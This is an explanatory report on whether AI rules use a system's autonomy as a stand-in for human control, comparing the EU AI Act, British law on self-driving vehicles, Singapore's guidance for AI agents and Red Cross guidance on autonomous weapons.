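# Autonomy as a proxy for human control in AI regulation

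## What autonomy, learning and control mean

The autonomy of an algorithm is the extent to which it carries out a task without human intervention, as people have set it up and use it. Many laws and guidelines on artificial intelligence (AI) treat autonomy as a proxy for human control. A proxy is a feature that a rule measures in place of the thing lawmakers care about, because the feature is easier to observe. Human control, the thing they care about here, is people's ability to foresee, limit, notice and stop harmful effects in time. The reasoning behind the proxy runs as a chain:

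more autonomy → fewer human interventions → less human control → more uncontrolled harm

The legal scholars Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) give a current version of this argument in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. They write that regulation holds organisations responsible on the assumption that their staff control the technology they work with. When an AI system makes decisions and carries them out without human intervention, they argue, the staff no longer control the activity, so control and responsibility are no longer linked. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) had earlier turned this reasoning almost directly into a ban. It suggested a threshold of agency, a notion close to autonomy, above which regulators could bar a system from energy, the military, finance, health care and criminal justice.

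People who regard autonomy as a sound sign of lost control accept the whole chain. Those who think autonomy and control vary separately dispute the middle step, from fewer interventions to less control. The computer scientist Shneiderman (2020), for instance, separates levels of automation from levels of human control and wants designers to aim high on both. The dispute over human approvers also concerns this step, because adding interventions does not add control if a person who approves every action stops little of the harm. Critics who think learning matters more than autonomy object to where the chain starts. They argue that people lose control because they cannot predict software trained on data, which can happen even with a person involved at every turn. The dispute about measurement casts doubt on whether the chain is needed at all, since a regulator who could measure control directly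 would not need the steps that lead up to it. The last step, from less control to more harm, depends on what the system can reach, so an unsupervised robot vacuum cleaner can do little damage beyond scratching furniture.

### Autonomy, automation and learning

Automation means handing over a task, or part of one, to a machine. A bank that automates its credit scoring may still have an officer decide on each loan, so a process can be largely automated while the machine has very little autonomy.

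*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020), which compares American policy on weapons and cars, reports another common usage: "automatic" for simple mechanical responses, "automated" for more complex systems that follow rules, and "autonomous" for machines with some ability to learn by themselves. It adds that many real machines fall somewhere on a spectrum. This usage does not suit this report because it makes learning part of the meaning of autonomy, so one cannot ask which of the two takes control away from people.

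Learning is distinct from autonomy. A learning system's behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, similarly describes machine learning as methods that derive models or decision rules from data. A thermostat is autonomous but has learned nothing, while a program that reads X-rays and leaves the diagnosis to a doctor has almost no autonomy, even though it has learned a great deal.

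Adaptiveness is a system's capacity to change its behaviour after people have put it into use. The EU's AI Act mentions both autonomy and adaptiveness in its definition of an AI system. A system can learn without being adaptive. If a developer trains the X-ray program and freezes it before shipping, the hospital uses the same program that the developer tested. A spam filter that retrains itself on whatever users mark as junk is adaptive, so last month's test may not describe how it behaves now.

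Both properties affect predictability, which is how well people can say in advance what a system will do in given circumstances. Nobody wrote the decision rule of a frozen learning system, so people can't simply read it, but they can test the system for as long as they like. Tests of an adaptive system go out of date because the system keeps changing. Firlej and Taeihagh make this point about self-learning weapons, arguing that software can't be exhaustively tested if it takes in data about its tasks in real time and behaves differently as a result. Reed and colleagues borrow the phrase "runtime behavioural drift" for a similar effect in AI agents, which are systems built on language models that pursue a goal by using software tools. An agent's pattern of behaviour can shift as interactions accumulate.

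### Autonomy that people grant and the ability to work alone

"Autonomy" has two everyday senses, and a machine can easily have one without the other. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) calls them self-sufficiency, the degree to which a machine operates without outside help, and self-directedness, its degree of freedom from outside control. A Roomba is self-sufficient because it can vacuum a room without assistance. The Mars rover had little self-directedness because NASA engineers controlled it tightly. The paper also describes a computer that is high in self-sufficiency and low in self-directedness. It can find the options, select one and carry it out, but it does each of these things only when a person requests or approves it.

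The chain concerns autonomy in the sense of freedom from outside control, which people grant to a machine. The machine's ability to work alone also matters, because people have little reason to grant autonomy it cannot use, but ability alone does not take humans out of a task. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat autonomy as a property of the whole deployment rather than of the model. The same model can answer single questions in one product and run in a loop of planning, action and feedback, with tools and memory, in another. Reed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of autonomy. The user of an AI agent keeps "goal autonomy", the choice of what to pursue, and gives the agent "solution autonomy", the choice of means.

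Regulators therefore cannot determine a system's autonomy by examining the model, and an operator can change that autonomy by altering a setting. Regulators also have to specify the task for which they are judging autonomy. Johnson and colleagues point out that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. The cars in the Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles organised by the American defence research agency DARPA, had to find their own way around a course, but a car that could do so might have been very bad at fetching groceries.

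### In, on and out of the loop

Three stock phrases describe people's role in a system's actions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the system acts without anyone's involvement. For example, if software detects card fraud, a bank analyst in the loop must confirm each block before the software applies it. An analyst on the loop can reverse a block the software has made. With the human out of the loop, the software blocks cards and no analyst is involved.

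*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out a finer scale, with ten levels of automation, long before these phrases became popular. Sheridan and Verplank studied how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. They did not expect to reach the top of the scale in such a demanding setting. The intermediate levels were a way to get some of the benefit of autonomy without a machine that could do everything.

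Most later writers quote a condensed version. At level 1 the human does everything, and at levels 2 to 4 the computer only offers options, from a complete set down to a single suggestion. Three of the higher levels matter most for regulation:

- **Level 5:** the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. This is a human in the loop.
- **Level 6:** the human has a restricted time to veto before the computer acts. This is a human on the loop.
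- **Level 10:** the computer decides everything and ignores the human, who is out of the loop.

Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the computer reports to the human afterwards.

Johnson and colleagues went back to the 1978 original and found that the condensed version had lost some of its meaning. The original table covered "a single elemental decisive step", but later writers applied it to whole activities that involve teams of people and machines. The short version of level 6 gives the human a restricted time to veto, while the original has the computer inform the human "in plenty of time to stop it", so the same level can mean very different amounts of control. Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels are in the right order. A computer that only supplies options looks less autonomous than one that selects among them, but if it filters the options and the human has no other way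 to learn what they were, it is not obvious which of them holds the power.

### Two routes to control

People can control a system by limiting it before they use it, which Firlej and Taeihagh call "control-by-design", or by intervening while it runs, which they call a "finger on the button". They found both in the US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without human intervention.

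Limits set before use include tests, certification, restrictions on where and for what a system may run, and caps on what it can affect. Reed and colleagues note that the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for what is in effect a driving test for the vehicle. Such a test controls harm only to the extent that it predicts behaviour on the road, so it is less useful for systems whose behaviour people predict poorly. A cap can work without such predictions. If a bank blocks all transfers above €5,000 from an account, the limit holds whatever the software using the account does, even if nobody foresaw why it would attempt a larger transfer. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise observe that some safeguards prevent hazardous actions without anyone first detecting a particular danger.

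Intervention during use does need someone, or something, to detect the danger. Sienicki and Sienicki give the sequence as detect, understand, decide, intervene, with the caveat that the stages can overlap and that an automatic limit may trip before people understand the problem. For a human supervisor, understanding and deciding both use up the same scarce time, so three probabilities are enough:

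$$P(\text{harm averted}) = P(\text{notice}) \times P(\text{act in time} \mid \text{notice}) \times P(\text{intervention works} \mid \text{timely action})$$

The bar means "given". The formula applies only if the person has to get through all of the steps. The steps need not be independent, because each factor is conditional on the step before it.

Suppose a company lets a software agent pay its suppliers' invoices while a clerk watches a screen and can cancel payments. In this invented example, the clerk notices 80% of the wrong payments, tries to cancel half of those before the money leaves, and succeeds in 90% of those attempts. The chance of averting harm is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36, so 64 of every 100 wrong payments still go out, even though none of the three rates looks terrible on its own.

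Suppose the company now holds every payment for an hour, so that the clerk acts in time on 90% of the errors noticed. The chance rises to 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.65. Control has nearly doubled, but the agent has the same autonomy as before because it still pays without asking. Now suppose the company drops the delay and makes the clerk approve each payment. No money can leave without the clerk's approval, and a refusal always works, so the last two factors become 1 and the chance depends only on whether the clerk notices the error. If the clerk has hundreds of requests to get through and spots only 30% of the wrong ones, the chance is 0.30, so control and autonomy are both lower than before. The 30% is an assumption, and it would take evidence to show whether real approvers do that badly.

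The two routes also combine. Go back to the clerk who averts 36% and add a list of approved suppliers that blocks half of all wrong payments outright. Of 100 errors the list stops 50, the clerk stops 18 of the rest, and 32 get through where 64 did before. (This supposes that the remaining errors are no harder to spot. They probably are harder.)

Time is the factor that definitions of oversight most easily leave out. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* takes human supervision to mean that people supervise an application whenever it operates and can switch off all or part of it. This definition covers watching and stopping but sets no condition on the time between them. Firlej and Taeihagh show why that time matters with an imaginary Weapon B, which picks its own targets and gives its operator a very short time to veto each engagement. Although Weapon B formally has a human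 on the loop, they ask whether a human controls it at all. If the operator's chance of acting in time is close to zero, the formula implies that the operator has almost no control.

### What makes a proxy good

To be a good proxy for human control, autonomy must meet three conditions. People must generally have less control over systems with more autonomy. Autonomy must also be easier to observe than control. Finally, the relationship between the two must still hold once people have a reason to game the proxy.

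The best argument for autonomy as a proxy is that it takes little effort to assess. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2023) lists precision and practicability among the requirements for a legal definition. One should be able to determine clearly whether a case falls under the definition, and to do so with little effort and information that is usually available. Schuett thinks that most definitions based on a system's capabilities meet both requirements, and suggests one of them, the ability to make decisions by technological means without human involvement, for rules aimed at loss of control. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020) consider an engineering body's description of AI, as technology designed to reduce the need for human intervention in daily life, too ambiguous for regulation. These judgements are compatible, because whether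 a person takes part in a decision is a factual question about a workplace, while the engineering body's description is broad enough to include a washing machine.

It is harder to judge in advance how well a proxy will hold up under gaming, but finance offers a cautionary case. Companies listed in the United States describe their risks in public filings, and studies summarised in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) found that disclosures about cybersecurity were associated with later breaches. The link weakened after the securities regulator issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to disclose the risk whether or not they were much exposed to it. The disclosures became less informative even though no company had to lie. Autonomy looks open to the same problem. If a rule applies only where no human is involved, a firm can escape it by paying someone to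 click "approve", and Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people in that position will eventually stop judging for themselves and rubber-stamp what the system suggests.

A rule that relies on a proxy goes wrong in one of two ways when the proxy does not match its target. In Schuett's terms, a definition is over-inclusive if it includes cases that do not need regulation, given the rule's objective, and under-inclusive if it omits cases that should be covered. Over-inclusion violates proportionality, the principle in EU law that a measure should go no further than its aim requires. Under-inclusion makes the rule ineffective. Schuett finds that capability-based definitions have both faults, and gives the example of industrial robots and vending machines, which can both manipulate physical objects but pose very different risks. A rule that covered every autonomous system would include the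 thermostat but miss the X-ray program, even in a hospital where the doctors had stopped looking at the X-rays.

Krafft and colleagues describe how the definition of AI can itself cause under-inclusion. They surveyed AI researchers and read policy documents, and found that policymakers tend to define AI by comparing it with human thought and behaviour. Such definitions suit hypothetical future machines better than software already in use. City government officials in earlier research, for example, had not counted automated licence-plate readers as AI.

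Schuett proposes defining a rule's scope by several elements together, as in a regulation that applies to facial recognition systems used for law enforcement and based on a particular kind of machine learning. This reduces over-inclusion, because each extra condition joined by "and" narrows the set of systems the rule covers. For the same reason, it cannot bring in the systems used by the doctors who no longer look. To include those, lawmakers would need to add a second criterion, joined by "or", that covers systems with little autonomy and poor control.

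## How civilian AI rules use autonomy

Lawmakers use autonomy in civilian AI rules to decide which systems to cover, rank their risk, set how much human oversight they need, and assign liability for harm. A loose link between autonomy and control causes few problems in a definition, as long as later provisions separate the dangerous systems from the rest, but it matters far more when lawmakers use autonomy to assign liability.

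The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, uses autonomy for the first three jobs. It places most duties on providers, the companies that put a system on the market under their own name, and some on deployers, the organisations that use it.

### What counts as an AI system

Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act sets out what counts as an AI system. Such a system must be machine-based, its design must let it work with "varying levels of autonomy", and it must infer from its input how to produce outputs, for example predictions, recommendations or decisions. It also "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes autonomy as some independence from human involvement and some capability to operate without human intervention.

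The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) make autonomy a necessary condition for being an AI system, but a very easy one to meet. A system meets it even if a person types in every input by hand, as long as it produces an output that nobody controlled or specified exactly. Only systems that people operate entirely by hand fail the condition. Adaptiveness is optional because the definition uses the word "may", and the Commission calls it a distinct concept from autonomy.

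The law firm Linklaters objected, in a commentary carried by Conventus Law, that most computer programs run by themselves once someone has written them. Word, for example, runs without ongoing help from Microsoft. The objection has merit, and it means that the autonomy condition excludes almost nothing. The inference condition determines which programs are excluded. The European Commission excludes a chess program that evaluates positions with hand-written heuristics, although it can play a whole game alone. It includes trained recruitment software that only suggests a candidate to a manager. If the company applies the suggestions automatically, the Commission regards them as decisions, but the software is an AI system either way.

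A thermostat that follows a fixed rule is therefore outside the Act, while a trained program that reads X-rays for a doctor is inside it. Nearly every system meets the autonomy condition in Article 3(1), whether people control it well or badly, so autonomy is not a proxy for control there. The broad definition also places little burden on companies. When the European Commission drafted its proposal for the Act, the estimate was that 85% of AI systems would face no obligations.

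### Which uses count as high-risk

The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. These are systems intended for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts.

For the Annex III group, autonomy does not affect the classification. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change. Software that ranks job applicants for a recruiter is therefore high-risk, just like software that rejects them by itself. Some data-protection and hiring rules, by contrast, apply only where human involvement is missing or slight.

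Providers can claim an exemption under Article 6(3), for example if the system performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. Human involvement can help show that the task is that limited, but a provider can't obtain the exemption just by requiring that a person take part. Nor can it split one system into several harmless-looking modules, because the Commission would assess linked components together, including AI agents that act together. Both limits are still only part of a draft interpretation, which the Commission published for consultation in May 2026.

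For products, the main question is whether the AI is a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed that term. Under its recitals, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, but not if it is intended solely for automation or convenience. Automating a function in a lift therefore does not by itself make the software high-risk on this ground.

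Autonomy counts in the ranking only when the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III. Article 7(2) lists eleven criteria for this decision. Point (d) covers both how autonomously a system acts and whether a human can override a decision or recommendation that may lead to harm, so the Commission assesses human control directly, alongside autonomy. Because point (d) includes recommendations, the Commission can also apply it to systems with hardly any autonomy.

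Under point (d), the Commission can count the one-hour delay in the earlier invoice-paying agent's favour, whereas a rule that measured only autonomy would treat the agent the same with or without the delay. Article 7(2) gives no weights, so the Commission has to use its own judgement when a system is both highly autonomous and easy to override. Another criterion, whether people can easily correct or reverse the outcome, would often support the same conclusion as the possibility of override.

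### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots and agents. The strictest of these rules apply to models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations). The Commission may also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, using the criteria in Annex XIII.

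One of those criteria concerns tests of what the model can do, including its level of autonomy and the tools it has access to. Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment that considers autonomy along with factors such as training data and the number of users. The European Commission nevertheless says in its FAQ that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

In Annex XIII, autonomy means a model's ability to work alone, since the freedom people grant the model depends on the product they build around it. Autonomy therefore serves there as a sign of possible harm, not as a proxy for the control people will have in a particular use.

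The Code of Practice for these models, which providers can follow voluntarily to show compliance, distinguishes autonomy from loss of control more clearly. Providers that follow it must assess loss of control as a separate risk, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They treat the model's autonomous capabilities as one possible source of that risk.

### How much oversight

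Article 14, on human oversight of high-risk systems, comes closest to using autonomy as a proxy for human control. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The idea is that a system that acts more freely needs more supervision. But autonomy is only one of three factors, so a provider cannot justify minimal oversight of a dangerous system just because it only gives advice.

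Paragraph 4 then describes control quite directly. Providers must enable the people in charge to monitor the system and detect anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe halt. These abilities correspond to noticing an error and intervening successfully. The paragraph does not separately require that people have enough time to intervene after noticing an error, although the general duty to make a system that people can oversee "effectively" arguably implies this.

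The same paragraph also fits awkwardly with the one before it. If oversight rises with autonomy, a system that only recommends should need relatively little. Yet lawmakers singled out recommendation systems when they required providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Paragraph 5 departs further from an autonomy scale. Before a deployer acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, at least two competent people must separately verify it, however little the system does by itself. (EU or national law can drop this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum uses if it considers it disproportionate.)

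In *Human Control over Automation* (2020), the legal scholar Koulu criticised earlier EU policy papers for relying on human oversight while ignoring research on its shortcomings, and warned that oversight would be harder to challenge once it became part of legal procedure. Article 14's mention of automation bias answers some of this criticism. But a provider can make overseers aware of the bias without making them better at catching errors, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors they must catch.

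The article also has no rule for how much oversight a given level of autonomy requires. Technical standards were supposed to supply that detail. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and are still working on the others.

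### Systems that keep learning

The Act deals with learning after release in separate provisions that do not mention autonomy. Under Article 15(4), providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Suppose a benefits office uses software to choose which claimants to investigate, and the software retrains on the fraud that investigators find. If it first sends investigators mostly to one district, they will find most of the fraud there, and the software will send them back. An official could approve every investigation without noticing the loop, because each one might look reasonable on its own.

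Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system that is substantially modified needs a new conformity assessment, the check it must pass before it goes on the market. For a system that keeps learning, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. Medical-device regulators take a similar approach in their change plans.

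Providers may fail to foresee some risks, so they must also monitor systems after release. According to Recital 155, one reason is that monitoring lets providers more efficiently and promptly address risks from systems that continue to learn.

All of this concerns adaptiveness, so none of it applies to a system that learned from data and was frozen before sale. High-risk frozen systems are subject to the Act's rules on training data and accuracy, but those rules do not cover how well anyone can predict an individual output. The Act therefore only partly addresses the concern that learning is the main reason people lose control.

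### What applies in December 2026

Much of this does not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because, according to the European Union, standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare. The following table shows the Article 113 date for each provision and the role autonomy plays in it.

| Provision | Role of autonomy | Relation to control | Position in December 2026 |
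|---|---|---|---|
| Article 3(1) | Helps define an AI system | Does not stand in for it | Applies since 2 February 2025 |
| Article 7(2)(d) | One criterion for extending the high-risk list | Listed beside human override | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14(3) | Helps set the amount of oversight | Partly stands in for it, beside risk and context | Applies from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for products |
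| Annex XIII | One criterion for designating models | Listed as a capability | Applies since 2 August 2025 |
| Article 15(4) | None, concerns continued learning | Addresses feedback loops directly | Same dates as Article 14(3) |
| Article 43(4) | None, concerns continued learning | Relies on changes foreseen in advance | In application since 2 August 2026, but without practical effect yet |

Lawmakers did not postpone the part of the high-risk chapter that contains Article 43, but the article covers no systems until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply.

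Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so companies should not count on another delay if the standards are late again. A high-risk system on the market before its date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For now, autonomy has legal effect in the Act only through the broad definition of an AI system and the designation of powerful models. The provision that ties oversight to autonomy will not apply for another year.

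### Liability in the EU

The AI Act contains no rules on compensation. The EU's most ambitious attempt to tie compensation to autonomy came earlier, in February 2017, when the European Parliament adopted a resolution asking the Commission to propose legislation on civil law rules for robotics. Parliament's members reasoned that the more autonomous robots are, the less they count as simple tools in the hands of a manufacturer, owner or user.

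Members proposed that liability should be proportional to the instructions people had given the robot and to its degree of autonomy. The greater a robot's learning capability or autonomy, and the longer its training, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be. Members also cautioned that courts should not confuse skills a robot got from its trainer with skills it learned on its own. That caution somewhat undermines the formula. A robot that teaches itself a bad habit is highly autonomous and a good learner, so the formula gives its trainer more responsibility, even though the trainer may have had little to do with the habit.

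The resolution is better known for asking the Commission to consider, in the long run, a legal status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would make the robots themselves liable for damage they cause. This is in tension with the first proposal, because greater autonomy would increase a trainer's responsibility up to some point and then shift responsibility away from people altogether. However, members insisted that, at least for now, a human had to be responsible.

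The resolution was not binding, and neither idea became law. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against electronic personhood in 2018, and an expert group advising the Commission concluded in 2019 that it was unnecessary. In October 2020, Parliament dropped electronic personhood and passed a new resolution proposing liability for operators, whom it defined partly by the degree of control they exercise over a system's risks. The Commission proposed a more modest directive on AI liability in 2022, which would mainly have made it easier for victims to prove their case, but withdrew it in 2025.

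The revised Product Liability Directive, which did become law, treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability for a defect that arose later, but not if it came from software or updates within their control. The directive gives no such explicit role to a product's degree of autonomy, but uses learning and control, which the 2017 formula had either treated as part of autonomy or left out.

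### Two problems in the UK white paper

The British government's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, separated autonomy from learning more explicitly. It described them as two characteristics that create a need for special rules, and it avoided a fixed definition of AI because new technology might soon make one outdated.

The first was adaptivity. AI systems trained on data find patterns that people often cannot see, or develop abilities that their programmers did not foresee. The government worried that nobody could then easily explain the intent or logic behind an outcome. The second was autonomy. Some systems make decisions without the express intent or ongoing control of a human, which makes it hard to assign responsibility for what happens.

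The two characteristics are separate because they cause different legal problems. Adaptivity can make it hard to give a rejected loan applicant reasons for the decision, even if a bank officer signed the letter. Autonomy can make it unclear who is responsible. If a program with simple, readable rules sells shares at a ruinous price, everyone can explain the loss, but the trader, the broker and the software firm may dispute who should bear it. The paper recognised that the combination makes outputs harder to predict and control than either characteristic does alone.

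"Adaptivity" in the white paper is much broader than "adaptiveness" in the AI Act. It includes systems that developers train once and then freeze, so it covers learning that the EU's provisions on continued learning leave out. The paper's account of autonomy already includes the absence of ongoing human control. Under that account, the link between more autonomy and less control is true by definition and can't be tested against evidence.

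The white paper asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety, transparency and accountability, within their own fields and under their existing powers, without making either characteristic a legal test. The government confirmed this approach in February 2024. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill to create them by the end of 2025. In October 2025 it consulted instead on an "AI Growth Lab", in which companies could test products under temporarily relaxed rules. Binding British rules on autonomy are therefore in laws for particular sectors, above all the law on self-driving vehicles.

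### Driving levels and the Automated Vehicles Act

The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from level 0, where a person does all the driving, to level 5, where the system can drive anywhere a person could. The levels describe who does what:

- **Levels 1 and 2:** the system helps with steering, speed or both, while the driver supervises constantly.
- **Level 3:** the system does all the driving under specified conditions, but a person must take over when it asks.
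- **Levels 4 and 5:** the system also copes by itself if something goes wrong, at level 4 only under specified conditions and at level 5 everywhere.

The important division is between levels 2 and 3. A level 2 car may steer and brake by itself for an entire journey, but the driver must still supervise it. A car's level therefore depends heavily on the role the manufacturer assigns to the driver, as well as on what the car can physically do. SAE presents the levels as technical descriptions and does not use them to assign legal liability.

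The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does assign it, using its own legal test instead of the SAE levels. A vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. Control here means control of the vehicle's motion, which is much narrower than the ability to foresee and prevent harm.

When an authorised self-driving feature is engaged, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and generally cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives. That person must still be fit to drive and is responsible for matters such as insurance. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", must ensure that the vehicle continues to meet the legal test. If the vehicle can make a journey without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator takes on duties such as responding to breakdowns. Under a separate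 2018 Act, the insurer pays the victims of an accident caused by a self-driving vehicle and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

Responsibility passes from the driver to companies as autonomy rises, but only after evidence about the vehicle's driving has shown that it is safe enough to be on the road. The government must set safety principles aimed at a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. Autonomy is a sounder basis for assigning responsibility than for measuring danger, because lawmakers can fix in advance whether anyone has to watch the road.

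The handover at level 3 is the weak point, because a person who has been reading may need many seconds to understand a traffic situation. Under the Act, a vehicle that asks its user to take over must allow enough time to prepare and must deal safely with a user who fails to respond. The user's immunity ends when that time runs out. The Act also makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way that could confuse people about whether it can safely drive itself without monitoring. Otherwise a manufacturer could imply that a vehicle drives itself while leaving drivers liable. The government plans to implement the full regime in the second half of 2027.

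### Singapore's framework for AI agents

In January 2026, Singapore published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy AI agents. The framework uses autonomy both as a sign of risk and as something to adjust.

Under the framework, organisations should first decide whether a task suits an agent. The framework treats high autonomy as making harm more likely. It separately lists factors that make harm worse, such as access to sensitive data, permission to change records rather than only read them, and irreversible actions. An agent that plans its own research but can only read public web pages would rank high on autonomy and low on most of the other factors.

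The next step is to limit the agent before anyone uses it. An organisation can reduce the agent's autonomy by making it follow a set procedure. It can also limit the damage the agent could do by giving it only the tools and data the task requires, which still leaves the agent free to choose how to do the task. The framework also recommends testing agents before release, introducing them gradually and monitoring them afterwards.

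Under the framework, people remain accountable throughout. Organisations should divide responsibilities among their staff and outside suppliers, and define checkpoints at which an agent needs human approval, particularly before high-stakes or irreversible actions. Because approvers may come to trust an agent too much, the framework recommends training them and auditing whether their oversight works. It also recommends telling users what an agent may do, so that they can take responsibility for how they use it. Each organisation decides where to put the checkpoints and how many requests one person can sensibly review.

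## How guidance on autonomous weapons uses autonomy

Guidance on weapons uses autonomy mainly to identify the systems that need special scrutiny. Under this guidance, whether one of those systems should be illegal depends largely on how predictable it is. The most detailed guidance comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes international humanitarian law but cannot make it. This law limits how parties fight wars and protects people who are not fighting. States have discussed similar ideas at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade, and in November 2026 they again put off deciding whether to make them binding.

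### A definition that ignores sophistication

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors detect something like heat, weight, movement or a radar signal, and the weapon strikes if the reading matches a general "target profile", such as the shape and speed of a type of tank.

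A weapon can meet this definition without a computer. A landmine qualifies, with a very crude target profile of anything heavy enough to set it off. The rapid-fire guns that protect ships from incoming missiles also qualify, as do some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until they find a target. A drone that flies itself to its destination does not qualify if a person picks the target, because the definition does not cover autonomy in navigation. A missile that locks on to a target someone has already chosen does not qualify either. The definition also excludes decision-support systems, which recommend an action and leave the decision to a person, however advanced their software.

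The ICRC ignores how sophisticated a weapon is because it is concerned with what the user knows. Neither a soldier who lays a mine nor one who launches an AI-guided drone swarm knows who or what will trigger the weapon. The ICRC has therefore treated "automated" and "autonomous" weapons as interchangeable in its legal analysis, whereas the common usage described earlier keeps "autonomous" for machines with some ability to learn.

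The ICRC's technical report *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) cites a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which found 154 existing weapon systems with autonomy in some aspect of targeting. Only 49 of them met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. Another 50 were decision-support weapons, which recognised targets automatically but left a human operator to authorise the attack. Conn (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, warns that decision-support software could lead to many more civilian deaths and still escape attention because humans are formally in charge. The ICRC addresses such software in separate guidance, but a treaty built on its definition would not cover the software, even if the people approving its advice stopped very few mistakes.

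### Why users must judge every possible strike in advance

The ICRC's legal argument has five steps:

1. The rules on attacks bind people. Those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must judge whether it is lawful, and they can't delegate that judgement to a machine.
2. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target, or the exact time and place of the strike, and probably won't know them.
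3. No person intervenes between activation and the strike, so the user has to make the legal judgement at activation.
4. At that moment, the user must therefore be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. The user must also allow for changes that are reasonably foreseeable.
5. A person can do this only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

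Suppose a navy activates a weapon for ten minutes over open sea, where only incoming missiles match its target profile. An officer can consider each possible strike fairly quickly. If the navy leaves the same weapon running with the same autonomy for a week beside a busy port, nobody could consider all the possible strikes.

The type of target matters because the rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. The ICRC compares a weapon that searches for the signature of an enemy submarine with one that searches for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over. The first is unlikely to hit a merchant ship, but the second might easily hit a similar truck full of fleeing civilians. A submarine is a military objective "by nature", while a truck becomes one only by use and stops being one when the soldiers give it back.

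Uncertainty about time and place also makes it hard to judge proportionality, the rule that forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander who doesn't know where a strike will happen can't easily say who will be nearby, and destroying a particular vehicle may be worth much less on Thursday than it was on Monday.

The legal scholar Aurel Sari disputes the third step in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets, and Sari argues that this duty concerns the particular object they are about to hit. A commander can establish in advance that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, but not that the object a sensor detects an hour later will be a launcher rather than an ice-cream van. A weapon that selects its own target therefore has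 to do that part of the checking.

Sari's example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that searches an area for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a match. People decide beforehand which radars are lawful targets and how close a match must be. The Harpy gathers the information and identifies the individual radar. Sari argues that if the law required humans to make every such determination before launch, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a position the ICRC does not take. The ICRC also accepts that attackers must keep validating a proposed target, and only the machine could do this after activation.

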